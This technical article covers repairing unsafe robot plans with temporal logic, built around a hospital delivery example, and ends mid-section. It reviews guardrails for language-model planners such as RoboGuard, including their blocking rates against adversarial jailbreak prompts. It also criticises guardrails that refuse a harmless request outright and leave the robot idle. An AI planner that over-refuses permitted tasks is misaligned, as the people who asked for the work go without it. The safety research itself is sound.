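# Repairing unsafe robot plans with temporal logic while keeping close to the user's request

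## What it means to repair a robot's plan

In robotics, plan repair means replacing a plan that would break a safety rule with one that breaks none, while giving up as little as possible of what the user asked for. A plan is a finite sequence of actions, or of places to visit, that a planner proposes before the robot moves. A repair program takes as input a map of the places and the routes between them, the safety rules, the user's request and the proposed plan.

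Much of the work on this problem uses temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing what happens over time. The best known is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. Roboticists adopted it because it can state requirements such as "never enter this room" or "collect before you deliver" without ambiguity, and because a computer can use a map to calculate a plan that satisfies such a formula.

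The problem has become more pressing since language models began to plan for robots. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe a common arrangement in which the model builds its plan from a list of functions that the robot can execute. A typical function, goto, drives the robot to a named destination and returns true if it arrived. Such a planner handles requests in ordinary language well, but the paper *EvoPlan* (2026) points out that a plan from a language model alone is not guaranteed to be executable or safe. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) add that a plan can read fluently and still ignore a required order of steps, or combine steps that look plausible individually but together cause harm.

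The simplest response to an unsafe plan is to refuse it. Most of the enforcement systems that Dantas and colleagues reviewed block the unsafe action, log it or abort the task, and none builds a safe alternative stretch of plan that continues to the goal. Refusal keeps the robot safe but leaves the task unfinished, so other systems use it only as a last resort. In *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026), the language model receives a report identifying the failed step and the broken rule, with an instruction to correct the plan. It may abort the task only if no safe plan is possible.

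If the language model starts again, the new plan may share little with the old one and may break a different rule. *GAVEL* (2026) therefore edits the existing plan. It simulates the actions on a graph of the robot's surroundings, applies any corrections it can derive from that graph, and returns to the language model only when it can derive none. *Hybrid LLM-based Intelligent Framework for Robot Task Scheduling* (2026) describes its repair step as a projection onto the nearest feasible plan, which it reaches by substituting actions, reordering steps, reassigning robots and correcting parameters. Neither description settles what "nearest" should mean.

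### A hospital robot

Consider a delivery robot in a small hospital with six places. It can travel each route in either direction.

| Route | Length |
|---|---|
| Dock – pharmacy | 2 |
| Pharmacy – isolation room | 1 |
| Isolation room – ward | 1 |
| Pharmacy – scan corridor | 2 |
| Scan corridor – ward | 3 |
| Scan corridor – nurses' station | 1 |

A nurse asks the robot to visit the pharmacy and then deliver to the ward. The language model proposes dock, pharmacy, isolation room, ward. This plan has length 4, and no shorter plan fulfills the request. But the hospital has two safety rules. The robot must never enter the isolation room, and it must pass the scan corridor before making any drop-off. Arriving at the ward or the nurses' station counts as a drop-off.

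The proposed plan breaks both rules, first in the isolation room and then at the ward. Deleting the isolation room from the plan doesn't fix it, because no direct route joins the pharmacy to the ward. One safe route goes from the dock through the pharmacy and scan corridor to the ward. It has length 7 and fulfils the request in full. Another safe route ends at the nurses' station instead, which reduces the length to 5 but delivers to the wrong place. The better repair depends on how much the nurse minds the change of destination, so a repair program needs a penalty for changing the request to choose between them. The rules alone can't pick out a useful plan, because staying at the dock is also safe.

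On this map, the drop-off rule is redundant as long as the robot keeps out of the isolation room, because every other route to the ward or the station goes through the scan corridor. The drop-off rule would matter if someone opened a new door, or if the robot had to break the isolation rule in an emergency.

The other feature of the example is that each goto action moves the robot along one route, and the plan lists every place on the way. If the model had written only goto(pharmacy) and goto(ward), a navigation program that takes the shortest route would drive the robot through the isolation room, since the ward is 2 from the pharmacy that way and 5 by the scan corridor. A checker that looked only at destinations would approve that plan.

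### Writing the rules in temporal logic

LTL builds its formulas from atomic propositions, basic statements that are true or false at each step. "The robot is in the lab" is an example from Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, a tutorial on the subject. The hospital needs six: dock, pharmacy, isolation, scan, ward and station, each true exactly when the robot is in that place. Writing down the set of true propositions at each step turns a plan into a word. The proposed plan produces the word

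{dock} {pharmacy} {isolation} {ward}

and the longer route to the ward produces

{dock} {pharmacy} {scan} {ward}.

Each set here has one member, but some would have two if we added a proposition for, say, a low battery. The word leaves out the route lengths, and "next" in this logic means the next place, not the next minute. The modeller could instead sample the propositions at fixed time intervals, as Tumova and colleagues note, and the same robot movement would then give a different word.

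The grammar is short. A formula is an atomic proposition a, or takes one of the forms ¬φ (not), φ ∧ ψ (and), X φ (next) and φ U ψ (until), where φ and ψ are themselves formulas. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, give the meaning of each on a finite word. Number the positions from 0 and let n be how many there are. Then:

- a holds at position i if a belongs to the set at position i;
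- ¬φ holds at i if φ does not, and φ ∧ ψ holds at i if both parts do;
- X φ holds at i if i + 1 < n and φ holds at i + 1;
- φ U ψ holds at i if there is a position k, with i ≤ k < n, at which ψ holds, and φ holds at every position j with i ≤ j < k.

A word satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0. The remaining operators are abbreviations. F φ ("eventually φ") stands for true U φ, and G φ ("always φ") stands for ¬F ¬φ. φ W ψ ("φ weak until ψ") stands for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ, where ∨ means "or", so ψ need not occur if φ holds to the end.

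| Formula | Meaning | Proposed plan | Plan by the scan corridor to the ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| X pharmacy | The second place is the pharmacy | true | true |
| F ward | The robot reaches the ward at some point | true | true |
| G ¬isolation | The robot is never in the isolation room | false | true |
| ¬ward U pharmacy | The robot reaches the pharmacy, and keeps out of the ward until then | true | true |
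| ¬(ward ∨ station) W scan | The robot makes no drop-off before the scan corridor | false | true |

The hospital has two safety rules. The robot must never enter isolation (G ¬isolation), and it must stay out of the ward and the station until scan holds (¬(ward ∨ station) W scan). The user's request is that the robot visit the pharmacy and later reach the ward, written F (pharmacy ∧ F ward). Both plans satisfy the request.

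A small slip in a formula can change its meaning a great deal. In the tutorial by Tumova and colleagues, a robot should keep off an epoxy floor, but the printed formula contains ¬G epoxy instead of G ¬epoxy. The printed version requires only that the robot be off the epoxy at some point. In the hospital example, the same slip, ¬G isolation, would let the proposed plan pass.

A formula can also fail to enforce the intended order. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019), which distils 22 reusable templates from 245 mission requirements in the robotics literature, gives the example of a robot that must visit the kitchen and then the office. An expert might write F (kitchen ∧ F office), but a robot that visits the office, then the kitchen, then the office again also satisfies this formula. Adding ¬office U kitchen rules this out. The nurse's request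 has the same form and would have the same problem in another building. Here the only route from the dock leads to the pharmacy, so the robot can't reach the ward first.

The choice between U and W determines whether a robot that never delivers anything violates the rule. For example, in the plan "dock, pharmacy", the robot fetches something and waits. This plan satisfies ¬(ward ∨ station) W scan, but violates the same formula with U in place of W, because U requires the robot to eventually reach the scan corridor. Even a robot parked at the dock would violate the U version. People nearly always mean W when they state a safety rule, but published templates differ. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, use U in their "avoid until" template, which they match to a "past avoidance" pattern from Menghi and colleagues.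 They note that the older "precedence" pattern from software engineering uses W.

### Plans that end

Standard LTL is defined over infinite words, which suit programs that never stop and robots on patrol. The formula GF kitchen, for example, requires a robot to return to the kitchen infinitely often. A delivery plan ends, so it is a finite word, and some formulas are weaker on finite words than they look. De Giacomo and Vardi showed in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that on a finite word, GF φ and FG φ ("from some point on, always φ") both hold exactly when φ holds at the last position. GF ward is therefore true of every plan that ends at the ward, even if the robot goes there only once, so a patrol still has to be specified over infinite words.

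The end of the plan also affects X, because the last position has no next position and X φ is therefore false there for any φ. Fionda and colleagues give a delivery agent the rule G (low → X charge), meaning that whenever the battery is low, the agent must charge at the next step. If the battery is low at the last step, the agent has broken the rule, and no change to its other observations can fix this. A designer who finds this too strict can use the weak next operator instead. *LeanLTL* (2025), a formalisation of these logics for the proof checker Lean, defines that operator as true at the end of a finite trace. The hospital's rules do not use X, so the problem does not arise there.

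### Rules that can break and requests that can finish

The safety rules and the request belong to different classes of formula. In *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, Kupferman and Vardi (2010) define a bad prefix of a formula as a finite word that has no infinite continuation satisfying the formula. Every violation of a safety formula has a bad prefix. G ¬isolation is a safety formula because nothing the robot does after {dock} {pharmacy} {isolation} can satisfy it. The drop-off rule is also a safety formula, and the proposed plan breaks it one place later, at the ward.

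For a co-safe formula, by contrast, every satisfying word has a good prefix, meaning a finite beginning whose every continuation satisfies the formula. The nurse's request is co-safe because once the robot has been to the pharmacy and then to the ward, it has done what she asked, wherever it goes next.

Replacing W with U would change the drop-off rule from a safety formula to a co-safe one. A robot that waits at the dock forever violates the U version, but no observer could tell at any point that it had, because the robot might still set off for the corridor.

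A program can reject a plan at the first step that breaks a safety formula, and a monitor on the moving robot can intervene just before that step. With a co-safe request, the program usually has to read the whole plan before it can report a failure.

### The rules as a machine

To check plans automatically, software translates the formulas into an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads a word one set at a time and accepts the word if it satisfies the formulas. The automaton for the two hospital rules needs three states: not scanned, scanned and trap.

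The automaton starts in "not scanned". In that state, {dock} and {pharmacy} change nothing, {scan} moves it to "scanned", and {isolation}, {ward} or {station} moves it to the trap. In "scanned", {isolation} moves it to the trap and every other set changes nothing. The automaton never leaves the trap. It accepts a plan that leaves it in "not scanned" or "scanned". With U in place of W, the transitions would stay the same, but only "scanned" would accept.

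The proposed plan visits four places, after which the automaton is in the states "not scanned", "not scanned", "trap" and "trap", respectively. With the plan that goes via the scan corridor, the states are "not scanned", "not scanned", "scanned" and "scanned".

This machine has only three states, but in general a machine that catches every bad prefix can be doubly exponential in the length of the LTL formula, as Kupferman and Vardi showed. They also describe a smaller machine for ordinary safety formulas. It has to catch only one bad prefix of each violating word, so it may detect a violation a step late. That delay is harmless in a system that runs forever, but in a delivery plan the violation may come at the last stop, and the machine could miss it.

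### From checking a plan to computing one

So far the automaton can only check plans. To compute them, a program also needs a searchable version of the map, usually a transition system. Tumova and colleagues define this as a finite set of states, a set of actions, a function that gives the state each action leads to, an initial state, a set of atomic propositions, and a labelling function that gives the propositions true in each state. In the hospital, the states are the six places, the actions are moves along the routes, the initial state is the dock, and the labels are the place names. Each move can be weighted by the length of its route.

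Control synthesis computes a plan or strategy that satisfies a formula by construction. It has to find one behaviour of a system that satisfies the formula, whereas model checking, as described in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013), proves or disproves that all the system's behaviours do.

Both problems yield to the same construction, the product graph. Each of its nodes pairs a place with a state of the automaton, for instance (pharmacy, not scanned). An edge joins two nodes if the robot can move from the first place to the second and the automaton, on reading the label of the second place, goes from the first state to the second. With six places and three states the hospital has 18 nodes. Start from (dock, not scanned), throw out every node that contains the trap, and only seven remain within reach:

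- (dock, not scanned) and (pharmacy, not scanned);
- (scan corridor, scanned), (ward, scanned) and (station, scanned);
- (pharmacy, scanned) and (dock, scanned), for a robot that turns back.

Every path through these seven nodes is a plan that obeys both rules, and every plan that obeys both rules is such a path. The graph can therefore also show when no safe plan exists. If the scan corridor is closed, only (dock, not scanned) and (pharmacy, not scanned) remain, which proves that no safe delivery exists on this map. A language model's failure to find a safe plan in ten attempts would not prove this. The proof is only as good as the map, because the robot cannot plan to use a door that the map leaves out.

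Tumova and colleagues distinguish three synthesis problems. In the first, any behaviour that satisfies the formula is acceptable. In the second, the behaviour must also optimise something, such as time or energy. In the third, the formula can be partly satisfied, and the aim is to satisfy it as far as possible. Plan repair draws on the second and third. The repaired plan must obey the safety rules and, within those limits, meet the user's request as fully as possible. RoboGuard, the guardrail system of Ravichandran and colleagues, has the same goal of safety "while minimally violating user preferences".

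In this sense, repair can include planning from scratch. A search of the product graph that builds a plan without using the language model's plan still counts as repair if it minimises the departure from the request. Ordinary synthesis, given the two rules and the full request as one formula, would return the route of length 7 to the ward, or report failure if the ward were out of reach. It would never consider the nurses' station. A repair program must consider it, so it needs a number for how much worse the station is than the ward.

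## Turning safety rules into formulas and checking the plan

In the hospital example, a person wrote two formulas by hand for a map of six places. Operators usually start with a vaguer rule, such as "do not block emergency exits", and the robot works in a building where nobody has listed which doors are exits. Someone has to translate the rule into a formula about particular places, and do it again whenever the building changes. RoboGuard uses a language model for this translation, then checks the planner's proposal with an automaton.

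### From general rules to formulas

Before the robot starts work, an operator gives RoboGuard a description of the robot and a list of safety rules in ordinary English. During the mission, RoboGuard also reads the world model, the robot's stored description of its surroundings. Ravichandran and colleagues use a semantic graph, which is a network of labelled places and objects, as the world model. Reasoning step by step from the rules and the graph, a language model decides which places each rule concerns and writes LTL formulas whose atomic propositions are the robot's actions. Its prompt includes the sample formula G ¬goto(region_1), which forbids the robot from going to region 1 at any step.

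The model that writes the safety rules is separate from the planner and never receives the user's prompt, so an adversarial prompt may lead the planner to propose something harmful, but it can't loosen the rules. Ravichandran and colleagues call this model the root of trust. The name also fits because the later steps cannot correct the model's mistakes.

Suppose the hospital's general rules are "keep out of rooms where the robot could pick up or spread an infection" and "scan every item before handing it over". From the infection rule, and a graph with a node labelled "isolation room", the model should write

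G ¬goto(isolation).

The scanning rule takes more inference. The model has to work out from the graph that scanning happens in the scan corridor and that handovers happen at the ward and the nurses' station. Then it should write

¬(goto(ward) ∨ goto(station)) W goto(scan).

If the hospital turned the isolation room into a linen store and someone updated the graph, the isolation formula should disappear while the general rule stayed the same. Engineers wouldn't have to rewrite anything, but it's possible that none of them would have read the formulas in force at a given time.

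### Reading the plan action by action

RoboGuard turns the language model's proposed plan into a word, which the automaton reads. Because the propositions are now actions and the robot is already at the dock, the word omits the dock and has three positions. The table traces the word through a separate automaton for each rule and through the combined automaton for both.

| Step | Action | Isolation rule | Drop-off rule | Combined automaton |
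|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | goto(pharmacy) | kept | not scanned | not scanned |
| 2 | goto(isolation) | broken | not scanned | trap |
| 3 | goto(ward) | broken | broken | trap |

Reaching the trap state is enough to reject the plan, but it hides the violation at step 3. Using one automaton per rule would be more useful to the person or program correcting the plan, because it gives a list of broken rules and the step at which each was broken.

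Formulas about actions are open to the navigation problem described earlier, because they cover only the destinations that the planner names. Suppose the robot goes back to the pharmacy after the scan for something it forgot:

goto(pharmacy), goto(scan), goto(pharmacy), goto(ward).

This word satisfies both formulas, even if the navigation program routes the robot through the isolation room on the last leg. A designer can fix this by restricting goto to neighbouring places, as the hospital example does, or by getting the route from the navigation program and checking every place on it.

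### What happens to a plan that fails

Ravichandran and colleagues present the second stage as a short algorithm. Its inputs are the proposed plan and a single safety formula, which joins all the rules with "and". The algorithm returns the plan unchanged if the automaton accepts it, and otherwise returns the safety formula alone. A rejection therefore discards the whole proposal, including the harmless trip to the pharmacy, and any behaviour that satisfies the safety formula is a correct answer. No step of the algorithm removes the isolation room from the plan or finds another route to the ward.

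Their theorem nevertheless describes the result as a minimal violation of the user's preferences, and the project's website describes a plan that ["maximally follows user preferences while ensuring safety"]. Whether this is right depends on how one measures a violation. Let P be the proposed plan, and for any plan Q let

d(Q) = 0 if Q = P, and d(Q) = 1 otherwise.

If P is safe, the algorithm returns it, and d = 0, the lowest possible value. If P is unsafe, every safe plan has d = 1, so every safe plan is minimal. The theorem therefore holds under this all-or-nothing measure, but the measure also rates the route of length 7, which does everything the nurse asked, the same as staying at the dock. Any measure that gives credit for part of a request would score the two differently, and the algorithm's answer would then not be minimal in general. RoboGuard's procedure simplifies the 2013 algorithm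 of Tůmová and colleagues for conflicting specifications.

The robot could end up staying at the dock because the hospital's rules only forbid actions. A program that searched for the shortest behaviour satisfying the safety formula would find this one. A rule that requires an action, such as returning to the charger, would make the robot move, but only as far as the charger. Doing nothing is the right response to a harmful request, but the nurse's request is harmless, and only the first plan for it was bad.

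### Does the proof cover prohibitions?

The proof of the theorem relies on both the safety formula and the formula for the proposed plan being co-safe, meaning that a finite sequence of steps can be enough to guarantee that each is satisfied. The plan's formula is co-safe because once the robot has performed the listed actions, nothing it does later can change that.

The safety formula G ¬goto(isolation) requires the robot to stay out of the isolation room at every step. No finite beginning of a run can guarantee this, because a robot that has stayed out for a hundred steps can still enter at the next one. RoboGuard's sample formula G ¬goto(region_1) has the same form.

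The prompt also contains the sample G (goto(a) → F ¬goto(a)), which requires that whenever the robot goes to a, it does something else at some later step, so it may visit a but not stay there. Over infinite words, this formula is neither safe nor co-safe, because after any finite beginning the robot could still break the rule by choosing goto(a) forever or satisfy it by choosing other actions.

The proof needs co-safety because a finite plan can establish a claim about infinite behaviour only if the claim holds however the robot continues after the plan. Finite-trace semantics removes this need by treating the word as ending when the plan ends. G ¬goto(isolation) then holds if no action in the plan is goto(isolation), and an automaton can decide this at the last action. Dantas and colleagues define satisfaction this way for plans from language-model agents in general. The guarantee therefore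 holds for the checked plan but not for what the robot does afterwards, so each new plan needs its own check. RoboGuard can check each one because it runs inside the robot's control loop.

Padding the finished plan with endless idle steps would allow us to keep the infinite semantics, but it can give the wrong result. It works for G ¬goto(isolation). However, goto(a) is false in an idle step, so a robot that drives to an emergency exit and parks there would satisfy G (goto(a) → F ¬goto(a)), which is presumably the opposite of what the rule's author wanted. Finite-trace semantics also handles this case correctly. If goto(a) is the last action, the plan fails because there is no later step at which ¬goto(a) could be true.

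### How RoboGuard performed

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard against seven harmful behaviours, including harming people and blocking emergency exits. They used 70 prompts and ran 210 evaluations for each type of adversarial prompt. The robot carried out unsafe plans in 92.3% of cases without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The rate with RoboGuard rose to 5.2%, or about 11 of 210, against the adversary who knew most about the system. They also tried 35 harmful prompts on a real robot, and they report that the rate fell from over 92% to below 3% across simulation and hardware together. On ten safe tasks, the robot with RoboGuard succeeded every time.

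The automaton correctly determines which words satisfy a formula, so the unsafe plans that got through must have satisfied the formulas in force. The formulas, or the propositions in them, therefore failed to capture the danger. The team's ablation of the rule-writing model's step-by-step reasoning also suggests that logical checking doesn't protect against wrong formulas written with too little reasoning. The ablation gave unsafe rates of 4.3%, 12.8% and, in the worst condition, 25.7%.

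The experiments test both branches of the algorithm, but in favourable conditions. The guardrail has to let good plans through on the safe tasks and stop the robot on the harmful prompts, where a robot that stands still counts as a success. Neither group of tests was built around the nurse's situation, in which a legitimate request comes with an unsafe plan. The results are good evidence that RoboGuard blocks harmful behaviour, but they provide much less evidence about how well it repairs plans. Ten tasks is also a small sample for judging its usefulness.

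### Asking an expert

In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues involve a person in the step that RoboGuard leaves to a model. A designer states each constraint in English, for example "Don't go to kitchen before bathroom". GPT-4 translates it, and an LTL expert confirms or corrects the formula before the robot uses it. The approach depends on an earlier finding that verifying a formula is easier than writing one, even for experts.

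The program first picks out the phrases that refer to places or objects, matches them to a fixed vocabulary, and replaces them with placeholders. It then translates the simplified sentence and puts the names back. It translates each constraint separately and joins the results with "and". During the task, an automaton follows the agent's actions one at a time, blocks any that would break a constraint, and sends the language model an explanation so that the model can choose another action.

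Yang and colleagues tested this on 20 household tasks in VirtualHome, a simulator, with one to five constraints per task. In one set of tests, the constraints covered only the order in which the agent visited four rooms. In the other, called "mobile manipulation", they also covered objects, as in "You must close the fridge if you have ever opened it." The safety rate is the share of runs in which the agent broke no constraint.

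| Agent | Four rooms: success | Four rooms: safety | Manipulation: success | Manipulation: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints given | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Constraints in the prompt, in English | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Safety Chip, formulas unverified | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, formulas verified | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The 100% safety rates are less impressive than they look, because the same automaton blocks violations and defines what counts as one. Comparing the rows for unverified and verified formulas is more informative, because only the translation differs. In the four-room tests, mistranslation lowered the safety rate by 16 percentage points and the success rate by 22. Some wrong formulas allowed violations, and others blocked actions that the task needed.

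The team then tested the system on Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, with up to ten constraints per task. The system completed 98% of runs and broke no constraints, while an agent with the constraints in its prompt was safe in only 34% of runs. The researchers assumed here that the verified formulas contained no translation errors. They also ran three tests in which the constraints contradicted the task. The Safety Chip aborted, while the two comparison agents tried to finish the task and broke the constraints.

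Expert review suits a fixed list of constraints, but RoboGuard derives its formulas from a world model that changes as the robot moves, and a hospital could not realistically have an expert check every update. As a compromise, an expert could approve formula templates in advance, such as G ¬goto(x), and the language model could fill in the locations. This would prevent errors of logic, though the model could still choose the wrong location.

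### Taking a vote

*SELP*, by Wu, Xiong and colleagues, replaces the expert with a vote. Given a command, a language model writes 20 explanations and paraphrases of it, and a second model, fine-tuned for the purpose, translates each one into a formula ten times. Formulas that look different can mean the same thing, so a program called Spot sorts the 200 results into groups of logically equivalent formulas. SELP uses a formula from the largest group.

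In one example, the command is that once the robot has visited A, it must visit B in the next step. Most paraphrases lead to a formula containing G (A → X B), but one, "visit A first, and visit B afterwards", leads to F (A ∧ F B), which the vote discards. That formula allows any number of stops between A and B, and it also requires a visit to A.

Voting raised translation accuracy from 88.4% to 98.0% on a set of drone-navigation commands, and from 87.4% to 95.2% on commands for moving blocks on a table. Wu and colleagues argue that a majority vote can give high confidence if the model is right more than half the time. This is true if the model's errors are independent, but in their results the errors don't appear to be. If each of 200 formulas had an independent 88.4% chance of being right, the largest group would practically never be wrong. The remaining errors, 2.0% and 4.8%, must come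 mostly from commands that the model repeatedly misreads, and more votes won't help with those. A large winning group shows that the model is consistent, but if a rule is ambiguous in English, the model may be consistently wrong about what the operator meant.

SELP uses the winning formula to steer the planner as it writes the plan. After each proposed action, the program moves the automaton forward. If the automaton can no longer reach an accepting state, the program sets that action's probability to zero and the planner chooses again. In one example, the planner gives "go to A" a probability of 0.75 and "go to B" 0.19. Going to A first would break a rule, so A's probability drops to zero and B's rises to 0.76.

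On 500 test tasks in each domain, 95.2% of SELP's drone plans and 93.6% of its tabletop plans satisfied the task's specification. The Safety Chip, which Wu and colleagues ran for comparison, reached 84.4% and 73.2%, and GPT-4 without any logic reached 37.6% and 30.8%. SELP had the advantage of training on similar tasks, and its rates fell to 86.6% and 87.2% when Wu and colleagues trained its planner on one domain and tested it on the other. SELP's rates in both domains are slightly below its translation accuracy, as expected if the program enforces the formula reliably but the formula is sometimes wrong.

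The two systems also differ on when a finite plan counts as accepted. Wu and colleagues require that the automaton reach an accepting state at some point, which is the right test for co-safe formulas. This test isn't enough for the hospital's rules, because their starting state is accepting, so the language model's unsafe proposal passes through an accepting state before reaching the trap. SELP's extra condition, that an accepting state stay reachable after every action, would catch the proposal. Yang and colleagues use a cleaner pair of tests. An accepting state must remain reachable while the agent is acting, and the automaton must be in one when the agent stops.

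### How often translations are right

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck of the whole field. They cite the low rates of semantically correct translation in *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests how well language models translate English into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. GPT-4o produced files that a program could parse in 96.1% of cases and a planner could solve in 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the same problem as the English text. The best fine-tuned model, a version of Google's Gemma 2, reached 34.2%.

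These numbers are a poor guide to how well a current model would write the hospital's rules. The models date from 2024, and each file describes a whole situation, often with dozens of facts, so one wrong fact makes the file wrong. Many of the errors also had little to do with understanding English, because the models kept declaring types for objects in domains that have no types, apparently by default. The gap between 94.4% and 24.8% remains more useful, because it shows that a planner can find a valid plan for the wrong problem.

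Newer results are much better for a narrow task in which the model supplies only the goal and someone has already described the domain. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on goals that video game testers had written informally. Each model translated more than 92% of the goals correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%.

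In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) run several checks on each generated problem. The file must parse, use only declared objects and known predicates, and yield a plan that a validator confirms. A language model then compares the problem with the English description. If any check fails, the generating model gets the diagnosis and up to two more attempts. Many problems passed every check but still did not match the reference version. Runs with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern. Some mismatches may be harmless, since two correct encodings of a task can differ in structure, but a problem with a wrong goal or initial state can also pass.

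Safety rules must be translated into LTL. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of this step in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*. They randomly generated 897 distinct formulas, turned them into English, and had three language models paraphrase the results. Claude Opus 4.7 recovered an equivalent formula in 67.7% of cases without examples and 69.0% with a few examples in the prompt. GPT-5.5 did so in 62.8% and 66.8% of cases. Some of the difficulty came from the English wording, since the average success rate rose by about ten points after reviewers rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases.

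Accuracy fell as the formulas grew. The best predictor of failure was the size of the smallest automaton for a formula, while the length of the English sentence mattered little. In a regression that held the other measures fixed, an increase of one standard deviation in automaton size cut the odds of a correct translation by more than half. This is encouraging for the hospital, whose two rules need an automaton of only three states, while some formulas in the benchmark nest nine temporal operators.

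But the formulas in that benchmark use abstract names such as prop_1. When Bayat and colleagues replaced these with coloured regions and rewrote the sentences as instructions to a robot, Opus 4.7's success rate dropped to 48.4%. The model also had to work out which region a phrase meant and what the robot should do there. RoboGuard's rule-writing model has the same task, with a less tidy vocabulary. Very little went wrong after the translation. The control software produced a controller for 97.3% of the correct translations it could handle, and every controller satisfied its formula.

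The same contrast appears in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), which describes a translator built for rules that refer to a particular context. It produced syntactically correct formulas 93.7% of the time and equivalent ones 27.8% of the time, still ahead of the older general models in the comparison, such as GPT-4o at 14.7%. *LTLGuard* (2026) reports large gains with small models from forcing the output to follow the grammar and from adding relevant examples to the prompt. The grammar can only correct a formula's form, and the examples did more to improve its meaning.

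### Finding wrong formulas

The errors follow patterns. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), current models handled most of a set of requirements well but repeatedly reversed the implication in one. Another requirement stated that only the user who started a call may talk and that the others may only listen. The models often covered only the speaker or only the listeners. A translator could make similar mistakes with the hospital's drop-off rule. It could leave out the nurses' station, use U where the rule needs W, or reverse the rule, so that every scan requires a later delivery instead of every delivery requiring an earlier scan.

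People notice when a formula is too strict because the checker rejects good plans and tasks fail, but they don't notice one that is too weak until a robot does what the rule should have prevented. Testers therefore need plans that should fail as well as plans that should pass. The table applies four short test plans to the three faulty versions of the drop-off rule, with places as propositions.

| Test plan | Correct verdict | Station left out: ¬ward W scan | U for W: ¬(ward ∨ station) U scan | Reversed: G (scan → F (ward ∨ station)) |
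|---|---|---|---|---|
| dock, pharmacy | pass | pass | fail (wrong) | pass |
| dock, pharmacy, station | fail | pass (wrong) | fail | pass (wrong) |
| dock, pharmacy, isolation, ward | fail | fail | fail | pass (wrong) |
| dock, pharmacy, scan | pass | pass | pass | fail (wrong) |

The plans in the first two rows together expose all three errors. The language model's actual proposal, in the third row, exposes only the reversed rule, so a team that tested its formulas only on real proposals could miss the other two errors for a long time. The plan that goes straight from the pharmacy to the station isn't possible on the current map, but it belongs in the test set because the rule should still work if the hospital adds a door.

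Software can filter out some bad formulas before anyone writes a test. It can check that at least one word satisfies the formula and at least one violates it. These checks take little computation and are worth running, but they miss many wrong formulas. In the *NeuroNL2LTL* experiment, 86.2% of all outputs were well formed and passed both checks, but only 27.8% of all outputs were correct, so at least two thirds of the formulas that passed were wrong.

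A formula can also pass both checks and have no effect on a real robot. In an example from *SELP*, a drone that visits the green room may then visit the purple room or the blue room but not both. The printed formula begins "G green_room →", which is usually read to mean that the rule applies only if the drone is in the green room at every step. A bracket is probably misplaced. A logic program would find a word that violates the formula, but only one that puts the drone in the green room and another room at once, so no possible flight breaks the rule. To detect this, the check has to include the constraint that the robot occupies one place at a time, and preferably the whole map.

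Bayat and colleagues have the user check the formula. Their program translates it back into English with fixed templates, so that G φ becomes "always φ holds", and computes a controller only after the user confirms the translation. Fixed templates are safer here than a language model, which might hide an error by describing the rule the user had in mind instead of the one in the formula. The templates would expose a missing station at once, but they are less useful for U and W, because "no drop-off until the scan" is natural English for both. It would be better to show the user a plan that satisfies one formula and violates the other, such as one where the robot fetches something from the pharmacy and never goes to the scan corridor, and ask whether it breaks the rule.

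### Finding wrong world models

A correct translation can still produce the wrong formula if the world model is wrong. If the graph labels the isolation room "store room", RoboGuard's rule-writing model has no basis for a rule against entering it, so the plan passes and the robot drives in. An expert reviewer of the kind that Yang and colleagues employ could easily approve the formulas, because they look sensible alongside the graph. The team's safety results also depend on accurate knowledge of the surroundings, which the simulator supplied in the VirtualHome tests.

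Errors in the routes cause problems later, when the robot carries out the plan. The formulas are right and the plan satisfies them, but the robot goes somewhere the plan doesn't list, perhaps because a corridor is closed and the navigation program has found another way. Comparing the planned word with the places the robot passed reveals this kind of error. It won't reveal a wrong label if the robot's log uses the same labels, so detecting that error requires an independent source, such as a camera in the corridor or a person with a floor plan.

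Testers can also damage the world model on purpose. Starting from a graph that someone has checked on foot, they can delete the isolation label, swap two room names or remove a route, then see whether the formulas and verdicts change and whether anything warns the operator. To find out whether a failure came from the translation or the map, they can run the same plans with handwritten and generated formulas, using each set on both the surveyed map and the robot's own. A failure comes from the translation if it appears with generated formulas on the surveyed map, and from the map if it appears with handwritten formulas on the robot's map. If a plan fails only with generated formulas on the robot's map, errors in the map probably led the model to write the wrong formulas.

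## Choosing how to measure departure from the request

Suppose a repair program has found four safe plans for the hospital robot:

- A: dock, pharmacy, scan corridor, ward (length 7);
- B: dock, pharmacy, scan corridor, nurses' station (length 5);
- C: dock, pharmacy (length 2);
- D: stay at the dock (length 0).

Which of these four plans departs least from the request depends on the deviation cost, the number that scores each departure. Under the all-or-nothing measure that Ravichandran and colleagues use in RoboGuard, all four tie. Finer measures separate the plans, but not all in the same way.

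### Counting unmet goals

One simple measure lists the goals in the request and adds up the weights of those that the plan misses. If U is the set of unmet goals and θ(g) is the weight of goal g, then

cost = Σ θ(g), summed over the goals g in U.

With every weight set to 1, this measure is a count. The nurse has two goals, a visit to the pharmacy and a delivery to the ward, so the plans score 0, 1, 1 and 2. Plan B gets no credit for delivering the item near the ward.

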